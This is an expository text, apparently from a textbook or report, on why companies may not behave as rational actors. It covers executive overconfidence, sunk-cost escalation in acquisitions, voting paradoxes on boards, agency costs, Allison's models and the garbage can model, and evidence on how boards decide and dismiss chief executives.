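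To tell these explanations apart, researchers need some evidence of what the chief executive believed. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found it in how executives handled their own stock options. A stock option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so an option to buy at $50 yields $50 if the share price is $100. Chief executives usually hold many options in the company that also pays their salary, so they lose both if it fails. A cautious executive should therefore exercise an option once the gain is large, well before it expires, and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who kept such options too long as overconfident about their companies. They also measured overconfidence by how the press described each executive.

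*Who makes acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher for overconfident chief executives than for others. If other executives had a 10 percent chance of buying a company in a given year, overconfident ones would have a chance of about 15.5 percent. Investors also reacted worse to their deals. The buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90 percent when an overconfident executive announced a merger, compared with 0.12 percent for other executives.

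These results are hard to explain as an agency problem. An executive who knew his mergers would hurt the share price would want to cash in his options before announcing them.

Inside information that the shares would rise might explain why the executives kept their options, but not why investors thought worse of their mergers. Investors may not have had the same information when a deal was announced. Still, if such executives usually knew better, investors should have learned over the years to welcome their deals. Later profits would be stronger evidence on this than the first day's share price.

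Executives might also keep their options to signal to investors that they have faith in the company. This makes sense only if investors think better of them for it, but investors reacted more negatively to these executives' mergers than to those of other executives.

Executives also have a tax reason to delay exercising options, because they can generally defer tax on the gain until they exercise. Delay is most attractive to those who don't mind the risk or have insured against it in another way. Tax deferral doesn't explain why an executive would buy another company, but a taste for risk might explain both late exercise and acquisitions. However, Malmendier and Tate found the strongest effect in diversifying mergers, where a company buys a business in another industry, and these usually make the buyer's earnings steadier.

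Low ability is harder to rule out, because a chief executive who manages his own options badly may also be bad at choosing companies to buy, without being especially confident about either. The press measure helps a little because it does not depend on options, but journalists may describe an executive as confident because he keeps buying companies. Overconfidence is probably still the best explanation of the average pattern. But so many executives keep their options for other reasons that doing so is weak evidence that any one of them is overconfident.

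Competition for promotion may even bring overconfident people to the top. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor in which this happens. Suppose 50 careful managers each earn a return of 10 percent, while 50 overconfident ones take larger risks, and half of them earn 25 percent while half lose 15 percent. The careful managers do better on average, but a company that promotes everyone who earned more than 20 percent will promote only overconfident managers. Guenzel and Malmendier reviewed the research on managers' biases in *Behavioral Corporate Finance* and concluded that selection, learning and market discipline are not enough to make managers rational.

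### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money that a company has spent and can't recover. Since no decision can change it, a rational manager ignores it and compares only future costs and returns. Suppose a company has spent 80 on a plant, needs 40 more to finish it, and could sell the finished plant for 50. The company should finish because finishing gains it 10, even though the whole project loses 70. If the finished plant would sell for only 30, the company should stop.

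Managers may instead carry on because they have already spent so much. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play executives who divided research money between two divisions of a company. Some students made the first allocation themselves, and others learned that somebody else had made it. Staw then told them how the chosen division had performed and asked them to allocate more money. The students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it the most. Those who saw the same poor results but had not made the first choice gave it less, so the results alone can't explain the larger allocations. Staw thought that people were trying to justify their earlier decision, and he called the behaviour escalation of commitment.

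In a 2012 meta-analysis, Dustin Sleesman and three co-authors found that people were more likely to continue a project when they had already spent more on it and when they were responsible for the original decision. But the effect does not appear in every experiment. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (2020), Negrini, Riedl and Wibral had participants make an initial investment and then decide whether to invest more to continue the project. They did not find the usual sunk-cost bias.

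Prospect theory offers another explanation. A manager who still measures losses from the price his company paid takes a gamble he would otherwise refuse, because a further loss hurts less than the first and a success might let him break even.

### When is it rational to continue a failing project?

The example of the unfinished plant shows that a project can be a bad investment overall and still be worth finishing. This happens often, because the remaining cost shrinks as work proceeds, while the value of the finished project may stay the same.

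It can also make sense to continue for a while to learn more. Suppose a drug company has spent 100 on a drug that now has only a 30 percent chance of working. A further trial costs 10 and will show whether it works. If it does, the company can spend another 20 to bring it to market and earn 60. Committing the whole 30 today would be a mistake, because the expected income is only 18. But the company can pay for the trial and stop if the drug fails. The trial gives it a 30 percent chance of making 40 after the cost of bringing the drug to market. That chance is worth 12, which is more than the trial costs, so the company should run the trial.

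A company may have other sound reasons to continue a project. Its engineers may be getting better at the work, or its managers may know something encouraging that outsiders don't. A company with a fixed budget may have too little left to start anything else. It may also want suppliers and customers to trust that it finishes what it begins. A chief executive whose reputation depends on the project may be acting rationally for himself, at the shareholders' expense.

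The bias is difficult to find in company records. Companies usually pay more for a business they think is good, so they could keep expensive acquisitions longer even without the bias. A researcher needs cases in which the cost rose by accident.

### Acquisitions whose price changed by chance

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found such cases among American takeovers in which the buyer paid with its own shares. In many of these deals, the two companies agree on a fixed number of shares and then take about three months to complete the purchase. Suppose the buyer promises 10 million shares when they trade at $10. If a rise in the whole stock market takes the shares to $11, the purchase costs $110 million instead of $100 million, even though the buyer has learned nothing about the business it is buying.

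Guenzel collected the exact terms of 279 such acquisitions that the buyers later sold, and matched each with a similar one that the buyer kept. He calculated how much of the change in each price came from unexpected movements in the overall market, and compared deals from the same year. A buyer at the 75th percentile of these chance increases was 8 to 9 percent less likely to sell the business in any later year than a buyer at the 25th percentile.

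A rising market might also improve the prospects of the acquired business, which would be a good reason to keep it. To test this, Guenzel first looked at market movements just after the purchase, when they could no longer affect the price, and found that they did not predict whether the company later sold the business. He then looked at deals with a price fixed in dollars, where a rising market did not change the cost. He again found no effect, but he had only about 90 such deals, too few to rule out a small one.

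The effect was strongest while the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in charge. A chance increase of the same size lowered the rate of sale by 13 percent under that executive and by 7 percent under a successor. Staw found a similar pattern among students. The difference also counts against explanations based on the business itself, since a new chief executive does not change what the company paid.

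Guenzel considered whether the executives were really protecting their careers, perhaps because their boards took sunk costs into account. If so, the effect should have been larger among younger executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them, but it wasn't. The effect was about twice as large in the smallest quarter of companies as in the largest, which he attributes to less sophisticated management at the smaller companies.

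Guenzel could not measure directly how much the delays cost, because he had no earnings figures for each business. The influence is also modest compared with that of business conditions: the rate of sale rose by nearly 50 percent when the acquired company's industry was in financial distress. Even so, his study is stronger evidence of bias than the merger research, because chance, rather than the executive, determined which companies paid more.

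### How well have the laboratory findings held up?

Thaler and Imas revisited the anomalies that Thaler began collecting in the 1980s. One of these, the winner's curse, also appears among experts with a great deal at stake. They cite oil companies, publishers who bid for political memoirs, and American football teams that trade for the first pick of new players.

They also describe mistakes in the stock market, where the stakes are larger. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, 3Com sold a small part of its Palm division to the public and promised to give the rest to its own shareholders. Each 3Com share would bring about 1.5 Palm shares, so it should have been worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. On the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95 and 3Com at $82. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, which was profitable and held about $10 a share in cash, was worth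 minus $63 a share.

If investors can misprice something this simple, their reaction to a merger does not reliably show whether the merger was a mistake, which somewhat weakens the evidence on overconfident chief executives. Malmendier and Tate averaged over many deals, which removes investors' random errors but not a general prejudice against confident chief executives.

Other laboratory results have replicated less reliably. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. Eleven produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was about two-thirds of its original size. An analyst should therefore be wary of a bias that rests on one striking experiment. The choices that prospect theory describes have stronger support. According to Data Colada, researchers have replicated its main patterns of risk-taking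 in dozens, possibly hundreds, of studies.

The current dispute is mainly about why people make these choices. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of $25. He also asked them to value "mirrors," such as 10 percent of $25 for certain, which is worth exactly $2.50. Yet people overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. Oprea concluded that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of working out what a complicated offer is worth, rather than from how people feel about risk.

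In a comment on Oprea's article, Banki and colleagues (2025) replied that most of his participants had not understood the task. Three-quarters of them made errors on the comprehension questions, and these people often chose options that were plainly worse than the alternative. In a revised version of the comment, Banki and colleagues explain how such confusion could create the pattern by itself. Suppose half the participants value a mirror correctly and the other half pick a number at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. If the mirror pays 10 percent of $25, it is worth $2.50, but the overall average is $7.50, which is far too high. If it pays 90 percent, it is worth $22.50, but the average is $17.50, which is too low. Random errors look like a bias because nobody can answer below $0 or above $25. The participants who probably did understand the task valued the mirrors correctly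 and still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

In a detailed response, Oprea said that some of these criticisms refute claims he had not made, and he stood by his conclusion that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, he added that he does not reject prospect theory as a description of what people choose, but is asking what the theory describes.

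Banki and colleagues make the stronger case about this experiment, because the bias in valuing mirrors largely disappears among the people who understood them. But those people are only a quarter of the sample, and they may be unusually good at arithmetic. Complexity could still affect everyone else's choices.

If people refuse good gambles because they find them hard to value, a company's finance department should be able to solve much of the problem by calculating the expected return. But directors who refuse them because they hate losses may agree with the calculation and still reject the gamble.

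### What can an outsider infer about a company?

Laboratory experiments can show that a bias exists and what causes it, because the researcher controls everything else, but they can't show how large the bias will be in a company. Professional experience was associated with a weaker bias among List's collectibles dealers but a stronger one among the Chicago traders. A company also has advisers, procedures and several people who must agree, all of which can reduce or strengthen a bias.

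Some biases also have opposite effects. Overconfidence leads a board to buy too many companies, while loss aversion leads it to buy too few, so an analyst has to say beforehand which bias should matter and why. For example, Guenzel's results give some reason to expect that a company will be slower to sell a business if the price of that business happened to rise before the purchase and the same chief executive is still in charge.

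A bias that matters across hundreds of companies may explain very little about one of them. The buyers in Guenzel's sample sold about 6 percent of their acquisitions in a typical year. Out of 1,000 acquired businesses, a chance increase in the purchase price of the size he studied would reduce the number sold in a year from about 62 to 57. Of the 943 businesses kept, only about 5 would be kept because of the increase. The full purchase price may have a much larger effect, but nobody can measure it as cleanly because the executives chose the price themselves.

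## Why an organisation may not act like one rational person

Even if every director on a board is rational, unbiased and well informed, the board can still make choices that would look irrational if one person made them. Sometimes the way the board counts its votes is enough to cause this.

### Three directors and three strategies

Suppose a board has spare cash and can expand, pay a dividend or repay debt. Its three directors rank the strategies as follows:

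| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expand | Pay a dividend | Repay debt |
| B | Pay a dividend | Repay debt | Expand |
| C | Repay debt | Expand | Pay a dividend |

Three directors, A, B and C, may have to choose by majority vote between expansion, a dividend and repaying debt. If A and C prefer expansion to a dividend, A and B prefer a dividend to repaying debt, and B and C prefer repaying debt to expansion, the majority's preferences form a cycle. Each director has a consistent ranking, but the board as a whole does not, so it fails even the weakest version of the rational-actor assumption. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

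The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. If the board first votes between expansion and a dividend, expansion wins but then loses to repaying debt. If it first votes between a dividend and repaying debt, it ends up expanding. If it first votes between repaying debt and expansion, it ends up paying a dividend. A chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three results by setting the agenda.

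Directors can also vote tactically. When the board votes first between expansion and the dividend, A can see that the board will end up repaying debt, which A likes least. A can therefore vote for the dividend in the first round. The dividend then beats expansion, and in the next round it beats repaying debt. An outsider who saw A's vote would probably conclude that A opposed expansion.

If each director were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or about 6 percent. Cycles can't occur if the directors see the options as points on one scale and each likes an option less the further it is from his favourite. Suppose the options are budgets of 50, 100 and 150 for the same plant. The middle director's favourite then beats both others. Nobody ranks 100 last, whereas in the spare-cash example each strategy is some director's last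 choice.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot solve the problem in general. He considered rules that produce a consistent group ranking of three or more options, however the members rank them. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever every member does, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how the members rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one member a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the group's. A points system, for example, breaks the last condition, because expansion can overtake the dividend when a director changes only where he ranks repaying debt.

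### Agreeing on the reasons but not the deal

Boards also have to agree on reasons. Suppose the three directors accept that the company should buy a competitor only if the price is fair and the financing is safe.

| Director | Is the price fair? | Is the financing safe? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

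The minutes would record that the price is fair, that the financing is safe and that the company should not buy. All three directors reasoned correctly from their own opinions and voted honestly, though someone who read the minutes might well suspect a hidden motive.

A majority of a group can accept each of the reasons for a decision while a majority also rejects the decision itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars noticed it first, in courts where several judges must decide both whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can all bear the loss of pay. Each employee thinks two of these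 conditions hold, but each doubts a different one. All three therefore oppose the purchase, even though a majority accepts each condition. If they voted on the conditions separately and acted on the results, they would buy a device that none of them wanted to buy.

List and Pettit proved that this problem, too, goes beyond majority voting. They looked for a rule that accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, treats all members alike, treats all propositions alike, and always gives the group a complete and consistent set of opinions. No such rule exists. For three directors, the proof is short:

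1. If the rule treats directors alike and propositions alike, only the number of votes for a proposition can matter.
2. In the acquisition example, "the price is fair" has two votes and so does "the financing is safe". "Both are true" has one vote, and "they are not both true" has two.
3. The group must accept exactly one of the last two statements. So the rule accepts either propositions with two votes or propositions with one vote, but not both kinds.
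4. If it accepts those with two votes, the group believes that the price is fair, that the financing is safe, and that they are not both true.
5. If it accepts those with one vote, the group believes that both are true together but that neither is true separately.

Their 2004 sequel, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compares this theorem with Arrow's and concludes that the two are related but neither follows trivially from the other.

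### How groups escape

A group can avoid the contradiction only by giving up one of the requirements. Many groups stop treating all propositions alike. If the board votes on the price and the financing and lets those results settle the deal, it buys the competitor. If it votes only on the deal and leaves each director's reasons out of the minutes, it doesn't. Because the procedure decides the outcome, the board should choose it before anyone knows how the votes will fall. Voting on the conditions also tempts B, who thinks the financing is unsafe, to block the deal by falsely calling the price unfair. And members may disagree about which propositions are the reasons and which is the conclusion.

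A group can also stop treating its members alike and give someone authority to settle contradictions. List and Pettit think companies do this implicitly by leaving such matters to the directors, who can still face a shareholder revolt. A board can do the same by deferring to its chair or chief executive. The board's decisions then become more coherent but reflect fewer people's judgement.

A board can also avoid contradictions by requiring a larger majority. If it has $k$ propositions to decide, the ones it accepts cannot contradict one another as long as each needs the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members. The price, the financing and the deal are three propositions, so each would need more than two-thirds, or at least seven of nine directors. However, the board may then reach no conclusion on some questions.

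Discussion can also remove the problem if it changes the members' opinions so that they can be ordered from most to least accepting. Suppose C comes to think that the financing is unsafe as well. A then accepts everything, B accepts only the price, and C accepts nothing. Majority voting now gives the same answers as B, the director in the middle, whose opinions are consistent.

Staying consistent is harder when decisions are spread over several months. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A different majority can win each vote. Similarly, a company could promise its shareholders a dividend in January, approve a plant in June and refuse to borrow in September. An outsider can't explain the refusal as part of a single financial plan, because nobody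 had such a plan.

### When managers have their own interests

Unlike in these examples, someone in an agency problem stands to gain at the company's expense. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to do something that involves making decisions on the principal's behalf. Shareholders are the principals and managers are their agents. If both look after their own interests, the managers will not always do what is best for the shareholders.

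The main example in "Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) is a founder who sells part of the company but keeps running it. A sole owner spends the company's money on things like a grander office or a favourite charity until another dollar spent this way would bring no more satisfaction than a dollar in cash. After selling 5 percent, the founder gives up only 95 cents of personal wealth for each dollar the company spends on these things, and so spends a little more.

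To put numbers on this, let $F$ be the amount spent on such perks, in thousands of dollars, and suppose that the founder values them as much as $20\sqrt{F}$ thousand dollars in cash. A founder who owns a share $\alpha$ of the company keeps spending until

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{F}} = \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = \frac{100}{\alpha^2}$$

A sole owner spends $100,000, an owner of 95 percent about $111,000, and an owner of half the company $400,000.

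Sensible investors foresee this. If the company would be worth $10 million without any perks, they will pay $4.8 million for half of it, which is half of what remains after $400,000 of perks. The founder ends up with $9.6 million in cash and shares, plus perks he or she values at $400,000, for a total of $10 million. If the founder could convincingly promise to keep the perks at $100,000, the total would be $10.1 million. The founder would therefore pay up to $100,000 for an arrangement that made the promise credible, such as an independent audit.

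Jensen and Meckling call such spending by the agent a bonding cost. The principals' spending on supervision and incentives is a monitoring cost, and the residual loss is what they still lose because the agent's decisions are not the best ones for them. Agency costs are the sum of all three. In the example there is no monitoring or bonding, and the company is worth $300,000 less than under a sole owner, although nobody has made a mistake.

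Competition may not make a company maximise its value. Jensen and Meckling argue that the manager's incentives are the same whether the company is a monopoly or has many competitors. Competitors that also need outside shareholders have similar costs, and a competitor with a single owner may be unable to raise enough money to grow.

Jensen and Meckling think that wasted effort and missed opportunities probably matter more than perks. A manager with a small stake has little reason to search for profitable ventures or learn a new technology. If the plant costs $100 million and has an expected return of $128 million, a chief executive who owns 1 percent of the company can expect to gain $280,000 from building it. If two years of extra work and worry seem worse than losing that gain, the chief executive will rationally advise against the plant.

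Jensen and Meckling assume that people are rational actors, but they don't extend that assumption to companies. They write that "the firm is not an individual" but a legal fiction that ties together contracts among many people. They compare its behaviour to that of the wheat market, which people don't generally think of as having intentions.

### Telling a conflict of interest from a bias

Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, distinguish between people who don't want to act in the organisation's interests and people who lack the information to do so. Biased managers are a third case, since they may want to do what is best and have the information, but misread it. All three can lead to a bad merger that looks the same from outside.

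Self-interested and overconfident chief executives respond differently to a change in their shareholding. Suppose a merger will cost the shareholders $50 million, but running a larger company is worth $2 million to the chief executive. A self-interested chief executive who owns 0.5 percent of the shares loses $250,000 on them and favours the merger. One who owns 5 percent loses $2.5 million and opposes it. If an overconfident chief executive believes the merger will make the shareholders $50 million, a larger stake makes that person keener on the deal.

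Other changes also help to separate the two explanations:

| What changes | If the manager has a conflict of interest | If the manager has a bias |
|---|---|---|
| The manager bears more of the cost | The harmful choice becomes less likely | It may continue, or become more likely |
| Shareholders or directors watch more closely | The manager stops, or hides it better | The manager may defend it openly |
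| Someone gives the manager better forecasts | Little changes, because the manager already knew | The manager may change course |
| The manager can invest personal money in the project | The manager avoids it | The manager invests |

Malmendier and Tate's evidence from stock options is of the last kind, because the executives who kept their options too long were risking their own wealth. A manager protecting a job, as some football coaches may have been when they punted, should also become bolder once the job is safe.

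None of these signs is conclusive. Higher pay can also make a manager more attentive, as larger sums seem to have done for the car dealers, so an improvement after a pay rise does not prove a conflict. A larger stake can even hurt shareholders, because a chief executive with most of his wealth in one company may turn down a good gamble that shareholders with many investments would take. Close monitoring can correct a bias as well as a conflict if the monitors have better information. The comparison is most useful when the predictions are opposite, as they are for the merger.

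Jensen and Meckling's article is also theoretical. It shows how a rational manager could harm the shareholders, but an analyst who blames a particular decision on an agency problem still has to show what the manager stood to gain and that he knew the decision was bad for the shareholders.

### Allison and the Cuban missile crisis

Political scientists had a similar argument about governments. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it responded with a naval blockade. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objected that most analysts explained such events by treating each country as one person and looking for an aim that would have made its action reasonable. He called this the rational policy model, or Model I, and proposed two others, which he developed in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*.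 In Model II, a government's actions are the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures. In Model III, they result from bargaining among officials who want different things.

Allison compared the analyst to someone who sees only the moves of a chess game on a screen. This observer would naturally assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that separate groups control different pieces and move them by fixed routines, or that several players with different aims bargain over each move. One of these players might sacrifice a knight, with no gain for the side, because this leaves his own rook as the main guard of the king.

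The Soviet Union was building sites in Cuba for intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones, although the intermediate-range missiles were more expensive and easier to spot. The three models lead to different explanations for this.

Under Model I, this is a clue to what the Soviet Union wanted. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, of the research organisation RAND, checked each possible Soviet aim against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that the Soviet Union was merely testing the American reaction, because that would not have required the larger missiles. The deployment fits better with a wish to quickly increase the number of missiles that could reach American cities.

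A Model II analyst would ask which organisation chose the equipment and what it normally did. If the Soviet rocket forces usually deployed both types together, they may have sent both to Cuba without anyone considering how visible they would be. The analyst would look for the same combination at bases in the Soviet Union.

An analyst using Model III looks at the people involved. Perhaps some commanders would back the operation only if it included the missiles they controlled. Letters or minutes recording such a bargain would support this explanation. If it is correct, the larger missiles are better evidence of politics in Moscow than of Soviet aims towards the United States.

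Model I, which treats a government as a single rational actor, causes the most confusion when a government does two things that don't fit together. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to deploy an expensive missile defence system while its relations with the United States were improving, and the American president called this a paradox. The combination is much less puzzling if different organisations were responsible for the two policies.

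Allison accepted that treating a country as a person is often a useful shorthand. He chose the Cuban missile crisis partly because it seemed to suit Model I, the rational-actor model, so well. A small group of men made the decisions under extreme threat. If routines and bargaining mattered even there, they probably matter more in ordinary decisions.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, noted that scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to the models' internal logic, and concluded that all three needed "substantial reformulation". One difficulty is that the models overlap. A rational leader may want the rocket forces to follow a routine because it saves time and prevents accidents, so evidence of a routine does not rule out Model I. The officials in Model III can also be rational, which makes their bargaining hard to distinguish from an agency problem. Model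 III also allows for so many players and motives that an analyst can fit some version of it to almost any outcome.

Allison's account of the crisis is also open to dispute. He offered his three explanations of the blockade mainly as a source of hypotheses, and as illustrations more than tests. In 1999 he published a revised edition with the historian Philip Zelikow. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought it still did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. The models are therefore more useful as lists of questions than as finished theories. Someone puzzled by a company's decision can ask what it was for, which procedure produced it, and who had to agree to it, and then look for evidence on each.

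### The garbage can

In Allison's models, at least somebody wants something definite. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, use the term "organised anarchies" for organisations where even this may not be true. The members have vague or inconsistent aims, don't understand how their organisation works, and drift in and out of its decisions. Universities are the standard example, but Cohen and colleagues think almost any organisation behaves like this some of the time.

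"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" describes an organisation as four streams that flow more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice. A solution can exist before the problem, as when a computer enthusiast goes round the company looking for something to computerise. An occasion for choice, such as a budget meeting, is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

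Decisions then come about in three ways. Suppose a board has to approve the lease on a new head office:

- **Resolution:** the directors work through the problems that people have raised about the move, and then decide.
- **Oversight:** they sign the lease quickly, before anyone raises a problem.
- **Flight:** the meeting gets stuck in an argument about working from home, until the people who care about it take the argument to a meeting about pay. The board can now sign the lease, but it has solved nothing.

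To see how often each would happen, Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation with ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems. In each of the first ten periods, one new choice and two new problems arrived. Participants put their effort into whichever available choice was closest to completion, and problems moved between choices by a similar rule. A choice was complete once participants had put in enough effort to deal with all the problems attached to it.

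They ran the simulation in 324 versions, with different workloads and different rules about who could take part in what. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40 percent of choices resolved any problems. In the versions with a hierarchy, important choices that arrived early fared worst, with 86 percent made by oversight or flight, compared with 54 percent of unimportant ones.

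Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that the simulated participants moved in lockstep, little like the fluid, disorderly process the theory describes. They concluded that the simulation and the theory were incompatible and that the theory was too weak a foundation for further research. However, the main result does not depend entirely on the original program. Fioretti and Lomi (2010), in *Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice*, rebuilt the model, let participants pass difficult problems to colleagues, and still found that most decisions solved no problems.

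In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) replaced the simulated participants with 64 real people. Groups of four faced eight choices and sixteen problems, and each problem they solved improved their chance of winning 14 euros. The groups made 62 percent of their choices by oversight or flight, compared with 60 percent in a simulation of the same task. They solved about three of the sixteen problems and did no better after ten rounds of practice.

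Knudsen and colleagues simulated participants who chose tasks at random, and these solved about six problems, twice as many as the human participants did. If everyone works on the task nearest to completion, which seems sensible for each person, they all crowd onto the easy tasks and neglect the hard ones.

The experiment supports the theory less strongly than the close match suggests. A computer moved the problems from one choice to another using the original model's rule, so the experimenters built in part of the result. The participants also had a clear common goal, whereas the members of an organised anarchy are supposed to have vague and conflicting ones. The experiment shows that capable people can make many decisions and solve few problems when they can't coordinate, but not that real companies often work this way.

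As Knudsen and colleagues point out, the verbal garbage can theory is compatible with so many kinds of behaviour that it predicts little. If a company's decision seems to make no sense, anyone can call it a garbage can. The explanation is more convincing if records show that the solution came before the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose a manager proposed buying the same competitor three years in a row, first to cut costs, then to enter a new market, and finally to acquire its engineers. If the board agreed in the third year, an analyst would learn little by asking how badly the company needed engineers.

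## How boards decide

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and the largest transactions, and can dismiss the chief executive if the company does badly. The rational-actor assumption is hard to apply to boards. Most directors serve part-time alongside other work, and many sit on several boards. They learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. They also get little practice at their most important decisions and little feedback on them. However, directors may catch one another's mistakes.

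### The minutes of eleven companies

Researchers usually have to guess what happened in a boardroom from what the company did next. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) read a year of full minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, and coded 2,459 decisions and updates. The minutes recorded what everyone said at 402 board and committee meetings.

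| What happened | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| The directors had only one option in front of them | 99% |
| They asked for more information or a later update | 8% |
| They changed a proposal or shaped a policy themselves | 8.1% |
| They rejected all or part of what the chief executive proposed | 2.5% |
| They did not vote unanimously | 3.3% |

About two-thirds of the items the boards considered concerned supervision, such as audits and financial reports, and only 1 percent concerned strategy. When one company lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the replacement and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers.

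The boards of these companies mostly decided whether a single proposal was good enough, which is closer to satisficing than to the textbook picture of comparing several options and picking the best. One board did face two options, in a dispute over the assumptions behind the financial reports. The directors refused to choose and told the parties to agree on one, and took a stand only after several months. The chief executive may still have compared many options before bringing one to the board.

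The 2.5 percent figure doesn't prove that the directors had no influence. A chief executive who expects the board to reject a plan will probably not propose it, so a powerful board might approve nearly everything it sees, just as a weak board would. The minutes contain an example of each. Two boards thought the chief executive's budget was much too high. One demanded large cuts and got a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged. In many other cases, directors who had argued against a proposal voted with the majority.

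The boards were also more active than the votes suggest. In 63 percent of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call them active monitors, though most of this activity concerned supervision rather than business decisions.

Ministers appointed these directors, who earned at most $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on results. Directors with shares in the company would probably be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations, where a chief executive may learn what the board will accept. But older interview studies of directors at large American companies describe the same reluctance to confront the chief executive.

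### When should a board fire its chief executive?

The dismissal of a chief executive is a better test of rationality, because economists have a clear benchmark for it and thousands of cases. The board cannot observe ability directly and has to estimate it from results. Suppose that ability adds $a$ percentage points a year to the company's return on assets, compared with similar companies, and that luck adds or subtracts a random amount. At first the board expects $a$ to be zero, as it would for any replacement. If the company's return has differed from that of similar companies by an average of $\bar{x}$ points over $n$ years, the best estimate of ability is

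$$\hat{a} = \frac{n\sigma_a^2}{n\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}\,\bar{x}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of ability among chief executives, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of one year's luck. The formula assumes that ability and luck are both normally distributed.

If $\sigma_a$ is 2 points and $\sigma_e$ is 4, the fraction becomes $n/(n+4)$. A company with assets of $1 billion that trails its rivals by 5 points in one year should estimate its chief executive's ability at −1 point, a loss of $10 million a year. If the chief executive would otherwise stay for five more years, a replacement is worth about $50 million, ignoring interest. After a second such year, the estimate falls to −1.67 points and a replacement is worth about $83 million, again over five years. If severance, recruitment and disruption would cost $60 million, the board should therefore keep the chief executive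 after the first bad year but replace them after the second.

In this model, a rational board ignores anything that affects the whole industry when it judges its chief executive. If a recession cuts every airline's profit by 8 points, an airline's board learns nothing about its chief executive from that drop.

### Blame for a bad year in the industry

Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, tested this prediction on 3,365 departures of chief executives, 875 of them forced, at American companies between 1993 and 2009. They first estimated how closely a company's share price normally follows its industry. For example, if it normally moves 0.8 points for every point in the industry, and the industry falls by 20 percent while the company falls by 30 percent, the industry accounts for 16 points of the company's fall. A rational board would react only to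 the other 14 points, which come from the company itself.

Boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor returns, whether the cause was the company or its industry. When the part of a company's return that came from its industry dropped from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability of a forced departure doubled. One set of estimates in Jenter and Kanaan's *Internet Appendix* (2014) implies that a 10-point fall in returns raised the rate of dismissal by about 29 percent if it was specific to the company and by about 17 percent if the industry caused it. Boards therefore seem to have made some allowance for the industry, but much too little.

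One defense of boards that dismiss chief executives after industry downturns is that, in an industry with few firms, a chief executive's actions affect rivals too, for example by starting a price war. The industry's results are then partly evidence of that chief executive's performance. But Jenter and Kanaan found that downturns had a large effect on dismissals even at companies with less than 1 percent of their industry's market value, which could hardly have caused its troubles.

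Boards might also learn more about a chief executive from a slump than from a boom. If so, they should learn most about people who are new to the job, but industry conditions had no larger effect for them. However, those conditions mattered mainly for chief executives who were already trailing their rivals, and hardly at all for those who were ahead. This pattern could arise because slumps expose weaknesses that booms hide, or because boards look for someone to blame only when results are bad.

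The most persuasive defence is that a slump changes the kind of person a company needs. Andrea Eisfeldt and Camelia Kuhnen's *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010) shows how efficient boards could dismiss more chief executives when a whole industry does badly. An oil company might want an explorer when prices are high and a cost-cutter when they collapse, so it might replace even an explorer who has beaten every rival. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* gives this account some support. After large tariff cuts exposed American industries to more foreign competition, companies forced out their chief executives more often, and those that did so then improved relative to similar companies that kept theirs.

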